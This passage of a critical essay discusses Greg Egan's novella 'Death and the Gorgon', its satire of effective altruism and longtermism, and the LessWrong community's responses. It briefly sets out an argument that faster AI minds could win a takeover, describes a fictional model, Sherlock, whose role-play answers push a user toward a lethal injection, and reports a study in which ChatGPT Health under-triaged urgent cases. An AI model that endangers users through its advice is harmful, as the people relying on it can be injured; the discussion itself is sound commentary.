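OG is a parody of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Egan mainly targets its longtermists, who think the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future. Neither term was in use when he wrote *Zendegi*, though Yudkowsky was already arguing like a longtermist when he advised Baez against environmentalism in 2011.

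Beth learns the doctrine from Professor Dwyer, who studies extremists and has interviewed people who left OG. The charity wants to maximise happiness for as long as the universe can support life, and expects a total future population of 10^56. Dwyer explains that, on this view, losing even a tiny fraction of those people amounts to slaughtering trillions of times more people than have ever lived. Her arithmetic is right, since roughly 10^11 people have been born so far, and a trillion times that is 10^23, or one part in 10^33 of OG's total. A believer who expects an action to enlarge the future by one part in 10^33 therefore has a reason to take it that outweighs every death in history. Hermes uses this reasoning on Ken. When Ken asks what his target has done to deserve being shot, Hermes says that it's complicated, but that the killing will make the future bigger by a fraction.

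Beth answers OG with a story about a rope. As a small child, she decided that she could beat the speed of light by swinging a very long rope round her head, since a rope a million miles long would only have to go round once every half a minute. A teacher eventually told her that physics rules this out, but within weeks of having the idea she had noticed the simpler problem that nobody could control a rope that long. She thinks OG makes the same mistake when it imagines that it controls how much happiness there will be in the next trillion years.

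This is the best argument in the story, and it improves on Egan's complaint in 2011 that Yudkowsky and Bostrom contrived their probabilities, because it works even if the future will be as big as OG thinks. Suppose a murder has one chance in a million of making the future a billionth bigger, and the same chance of making it a billionth smaller by exposing the charity and discrediting everything it stands for. The two effects cancel, however many people the future holds. OG has a reason to kill only if it knows which chance is larger, and it can't know. A longtermist could reasonably reply that some actions are easier to judge than others, and that preventing human extinction is a fairly safe way to help people who come later, but this doesn't help Hermes.

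Egan left the effective altruists he would probably like out of "Death and the Gorgon". Many of them give to charities that distribute malaria nets, and Egan's own first thought for a large donation in 2011 was tropical medicine. One LessWrong reader offered an innocent explanation, that a story in which effective altruists buy nets and save a million lives would be boring.

On cryonics, the story repeats the verdict of *Zendegi* almost exactly. Beth's husband, Gary, would happily have his head frozen if he had a decent chance of waking up with his memories and personality intact, in a robot body or no body at all. But he thinks freezing destroys too much, and that "you can't autocorrect a few keystrokes into a million-word autobiography". Software could only take a generic person with his background and add a few hints from what was left of his brain, which would amount to side-loading a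 dead person. Beth agrees, and says resurrection would be at the bottom of her list of things where a half-finished version might be good enough. Nasim reached the same conclusion about Virtual Martin, and like her, Gary and Beth don't object to the aim.

A place in the vault costs half a million dollars, the same amount Caplan offered Nasim on her doorstep in *Zendegi*. Caplan had the money, but Aden has gone from a junior software job to unemployment and minimum-wage work, and Anna's online appeal has raised $700.

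The biggest change from *Zendegi* is that the believers are poor. Churchland was a foolish billionaire who lost money he could spare. Anna is likeable, and Egan carefully explains how a sensible person came to believe all this. At fifteen she wrote about astronomy and playing the cello with an energy that reminds Beth of her own daughter. Then she joined forums that claimed to teach clear thinking but mixed genuine debunking of fallacies with talk of superintelligent AI and simulated universes. She was sceptical at first, but her friends there wore her down. Beth's sympathy has limits, and she compares the forums to the religious schools where a Taliban commander boasted that he could find an endless supply of suicide bombers.

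Reviewers outside the dispute recognised the kind of group Egan was satirising. Takács (2024), in *AI tomorrow, or today?*, recommended the novella for its treatment of AI in policing and of "strange yet eerily familiar tech cults". Short SF Reviews' *Death and the Gorgon by Greg Egan* (2024) praised the mystery but singled out the culture around the frozen brains as the standout, and interpreted the story as mocking Silicon Valley futurists.

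### What Zack Davis conceded

LessWrong's main response was the essay *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, by Zack M. Davis, a long-standing member who had often criticised the community. He admits that the story satirises a subculture he can't credibly claim to be outside. Insiders see effective altruists, the institute's people and various other factions as separate groups that hate each other, but he thinks it would help nobody to insist that Egan meant somebody else.

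Davis says OG isn't a fair portrayal, but concedes that it isn't a purely invented strawman either. Dwyer tells Beth that OG doesn't regard climate change as an existential threat, and Davis says this is true of real effective altruism. He also recognizes the website behind Egan's forums that pluck probabilities out of the air. Davis writes that the anger of the professor's informants about "the hubris, the deception, and the waste of money" resonated with him.

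Dwyer also says that OG treats any delay in spreading through space as equivalent to murdering the people who will never exist because of it. Davis recognises this as a somewhat uncharitable summary of a real paper by Bostrom, "Astronomical Waste", and adds in a note that Bostrom's conclusion was different. If the resources within our reach will last a billion years, a year's delay wastes about a billionth of them, whereas one percentage point of extinction risk puts a hundredth of them at stake. Removing that risk is worth ten million years of delay, so a follower of Bostrom should be in no hurry. Dwyer does mention that OG's programme starts with not wiping ourselves out, but Egan does not develop the point.

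Davis reads even the murders as a comment on a real habit among effective altruists of letting the end justify the means. Their organisations didn't sell killings, but they did take money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who Davis says founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to make money for the movement. FTX turned out to be a vast fraud. The charities didn't know that, but Davis anticipates this defence and points out that most people at OG wouldn't have known about the assassins either. The comparison is still a little unfair to the charities, because the people running the crime in the story work for OG itself.

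### What he disputed

Davis's main criticism is that the satire dismisses ideas without answering them. According to the narration, a bright teenager could have had fun analysing and puncturing the forums' scenarios, but nobody in the story punctures them. He writes that having a criticism is different from "merely asserting that it could exist". He also notes that an idea isn't false just because science fiction writers have used it, which Egan of all people should know.

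Davis discusses two of the ideas that Egan lists as clichés. One is that the universe is a simulation. Bostrom argues that, on certain assumptions about minds and evidence, if future civilisations can simulate their ancestors, then either they will choose not to or we are probably in a simulation, because simulated histories would outnumber the real one. The other idea is that aliens will overrun us if we are slow to settle the galaxy. Davis traces this to work on why we see no aliens by Hanson and colleagues. They argue that a civilisation that expands fast enough is hard to see coming, so almost everyone either sees nothing or has already been overrun. Davis finds both arguments reasonable. He says that if a cult has fooled him, the narrator's sarcasm isn't helping him snap out of it.

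He is right about that passage. But he concedes in his notes that satire may be the wrong place for detailed counter-arguments, and that the rope is a substantive counter-argument. A commenter took the defence of Egan further. In the commenter's interpretation, Beth thinks AI is so far off that nothing we do now can affect the danger, but she doesn't deny that it could be dangerous. She thinks simulations and aliens might also be real without giving anyone a reason to act. The commenter pointed out that Egan argues at more length about cryonics and chatbots, which already exist.

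This charitable reading makes Egan's position depend on when powerful AI arrives. The rope is a good comparison if powerful AI is a century away, but if it is ten years away, the people who write its rules and train its early versions are holding a much shorter rope. Neither the story nor the comment gives any reason to favor the longer estimate.

The ending puzzled Davis most. Beth's last line mocks "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent". "They" could mean the fools, one of whom expects to wake up owning seventy-two planets, but Davis takes it to mean computers, and the narration's earlier phrase about omnipotent AIs supports him. He asks why, of all the things wrong with this group, Egan singles out the idea that AI could become very powerful. He lists academics who signed a 2023 statement that the world should give high priority to the risk of extinction from AI, including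 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. Their signatures make it hard to treat the risk as something only cultists believe in, though they don't prove that it is real.

### Why the hostility?

Davis finds Egan's dislike of "us" odd because they share so many premises. Egan's fiction includes artificial minds whose goals conflict with their creators', as in "Crystal Nights". In *Diaspora*, the software people run 800 times faster than people of flesh, which gives them more than two years of thinking time per day. They happen to be peaceful, but Davis observes that they could surely have won a war. He doesn't see why anyone who accepts that AI could have both conflicting goals and a competitive advantage would find an AI takeover far-fetched, since empires have often conquered weaker countries.

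He notes that Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* mentions a fictional theorem, a form of cognitive universality, that general intelligence can surpass the human kind only in speed and memory. The example from *Diaspora* shows the limits of this idea better than the Aztec example in the older LessWrong argument, because speed alone would decide the war.

Davis would have expected Egan to see rationalists as people who shared his interests but had reached somewhat different conclusions, but Egan evidently doesn't. When someone on Twitter found it funny that LessWrong readers liked his books, Egan replied that they had noticed his mockery, but that some still liked the "early, funny ones", written before the cult existed. The phrase comes from Woody Allen's film *Stardust Memories*, where fans keep telling a director they prefer his early, funny films. Davis answered that he did like the later work,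 including "Death and the Gorgon", and that letting a disagreement about AI spoil a good story would go against what both Egan and LessWrong had taught him.

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and one of LessWrong's best-known members, attributed Egan's hostility to "the narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for the bitterness between groups that are nearly alike. He also suspected a political motive. Egan has campaigned about Australia's treatment of refugees, and Gwern thought Egan saw anything that distracted from such causes as the enemy.

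Gwern's other evidence was less convincing. He accused Egan of crankery over a web page where Egan complained that Google showed photographs of other men beside his biography, and said Egan claimed there to have disproved AI. Another participant checked the page and found only the claim that it was laughable to think Google would ever use its over-hyped "AI" to make sense of information on the web. This prediction about one company's methods has turned out badly, as the participant agreed when somebody pointed to Google's Gemini. But Egan had not claimed that machines can't think, and he has never believed it.

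Gwern also reported that Egan had blocked him on Twitter many years earlier, although as far as he could recall he had never emailed Egan, replied to him or tweeted at him. The other participant found this "kind of weird", but thought the same of Gwern's locked account. Gwern replied that he had locked it only recently, after Elon Musk followed him. The block shows that Egan wanted nothing to do with Gwern, or with a group he associated with Gwern, but not why. Egan may never have singled him out, since Twitter for some years let users import shared block lists.

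A simpler explanation is Egan's old complaint about "SF-grade" ideas, which also applies to people who share his premises. Sharing them may even make things worse, since people who start from the same ideas and then ask dying strangers to stake their lives on them are much harder to ignore than people who never cared about those ideas.

### Sherlock and the injection

The language model is new since *Zendegi*. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it is given, and Sherlock is one that a company presents as a colleague. It makes bad puns with Ken and writes a rap about how they would take a bullet for each other. Davis remarked that in Egan's novels of the 1990s such a gadget would have been part of the background of an advanced world, while here Egan uses it mainly to rebuke people who are too impressed by ChatGPT.

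After the sting, Beth reads the lines that Sherlock was sending to Ken. Sherlock had predicted that the dying man Ken was playing would hesitate, then "go ahead and take the injection". It had no real understanding that Ken might act on its words.

Davis thought this was a realistic failure for a model about as capable as GPT-4, the strongest ChatGPT model when the story came out. A human partner would have kept track of what the needle might do to Ken, but a model playing a character probably wouldn't. Another commenter disagreed about where the fault lay. He expected a good model to warn Ken if Ken asked whether to inject himself, but Ken had asked what a cultist would do, and the honest answer is that the cultist would inject. The commenter said that he would answer yes if asked whether a member of the Peoples Temple would have drunk the poison at Jonestown in 1978, and that nobody could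 infer from this that he was a bad friend.

He had not yet bought the story, but his point fits it well. Sherlock answered the question correctly, and the danger came from Ken's habit of treating its answers as a friend's advice. Egan seems to agree, since Beth concludes that the makers had built useful tools, but should add safeguards and drop the pretence of companionship. Sherlock is very useful to her. It finds Professor Dwyer, spots that Anna's posts resemble Aden's, and impersonates three believers well enough to fool OG. It also works out Anna's real name, which the police shouldn't have done without a warrant, and Beth uses the name anyway. She breaks the rules because she guesses the result will justify it. Doing so saves a life, but she still expects to answer for it in court.

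Some readers went further than Ken. One described reading ChatGPT the chapter of *Diaspora* in which a software mind becomes self-aware, to help ChatGPT understand itself. Davis said that this was exactly what Egan was reacting to. Another commenter thought that was close to a strawman. This commenter didn't believe that language models were people but had no test that could tell, and worried that anyone who dismisses them without a test will go on doing so when the machines really are conscious, a worry Egan himself had in the 1990s.

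### Readers who act on strange ideas

The plot of Egan's 2023 short story "Didicosm" helps to explain the tone of "Death and the Gorgon". A man reads a popular science book which claims that the universe is infinite and contains every possible version of his life, and he kills himself in the hope of living on in a better one. His daughter becomes a cosmologist to prove the book wrong. *An Angry Review of Greg Egan's "Didicosm"*, posted on LessWrong, objected to the story partly because it includes people with political power who had wrongly believed that AI was about to "bootstrap" itself to superintelligence. The reviewer recognised himself in the jibe. A commenter added that it is easy to win an argument about the future by setting a story there and announcing that nothing happened.

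Another commenter, Mitchell, thought the story was more personal. He suspected that Egan had become very uncomfortable with people who try to live out scenarios of transcendence from science fiction. He noted that Egan had not written in a long time about a character who starts out human and ends up on a better plane of existence. He wondered whether Egan feared, or even felt guilty, that writers like him were spreading exciting falsehoods that would wreck some readers' lives.

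"Death and the Gorgon" fits the fear. Aden and Anna both believe what the narration calls stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction, and one of them dies as a result. The guilt is more doubtful, since Egan told Blackford that his quarrel with transhumanists didn't depend on his novels. Someone else in the thread replied to Mitchell that Egan dislikes repeating himself and has already explored transcendence thoroughly, and that his stated reasons for doubting AI are better taken at face value. A reader commenting on Davis's essay supported the first point, saying that Egan's recent novels are as wild as ever in their physics, but that the ones this reader knew have no uploads, immortality or artificial minds.

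### What Egan has said since

On *Greg Egan's Home Page*, Egan asks people not to request interviews, or to ask for feedback on "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots". His views since 2024 therefore come mostly from short social media posts about products that people can already use. In November 2025 Google's AI summary told him that it was sunny in his suburb at 10:23 at night, and he asked whether this was what the company was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips to do. In February 2026 he quoted a newspaper report of a study of ChatGPT Health, in which the service advised staying at home or booking a routine appointment in 51.6 per cent of the cases that needed immediate hospital care. Two weeks later he posted a finding that biased AI writing tools shift people's opinions even when researchers warn them about the bias.

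The study of ChatGPT Health is the closest real parallel to Sherlock's whisper in Ken's ear. None of these posts addresses whether much more capable systems could be dangerous, which is what the rationalists want to argue about, so someone could accept all of Egan's complaints about chatbots and still worry about more advanced ones.

Egan has also continued to write stories about machines that tell people what to say. He describes "Understudies", published in Clarkesworld in October 2025, as set in a future where rich children grow up with a "digital Cyrano" that helps them sweet-talk their way into the best jobs, while four friends train to show that other kinds of minds might still have the edge. Like Caplan in Zendegi, the rich in this story use their money to secure a future, though for their children rather than themselves.

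In February 2026, after two nights of radio discussion about "griefbots", chatbots that imitate the dead for their families, Egan wrote a post urging people to say what their loved ones need to hear now, "with your own voice and your own intention", before some "slimy techbro" could exploit their grief. He also urged them to tell their families that they didn't want their faces "drawn in crayon on a clumsy digital sock puppet". Martin has the same idea in *Zendegi* (2010), and Egan spends half the novel on why a good man might want it.
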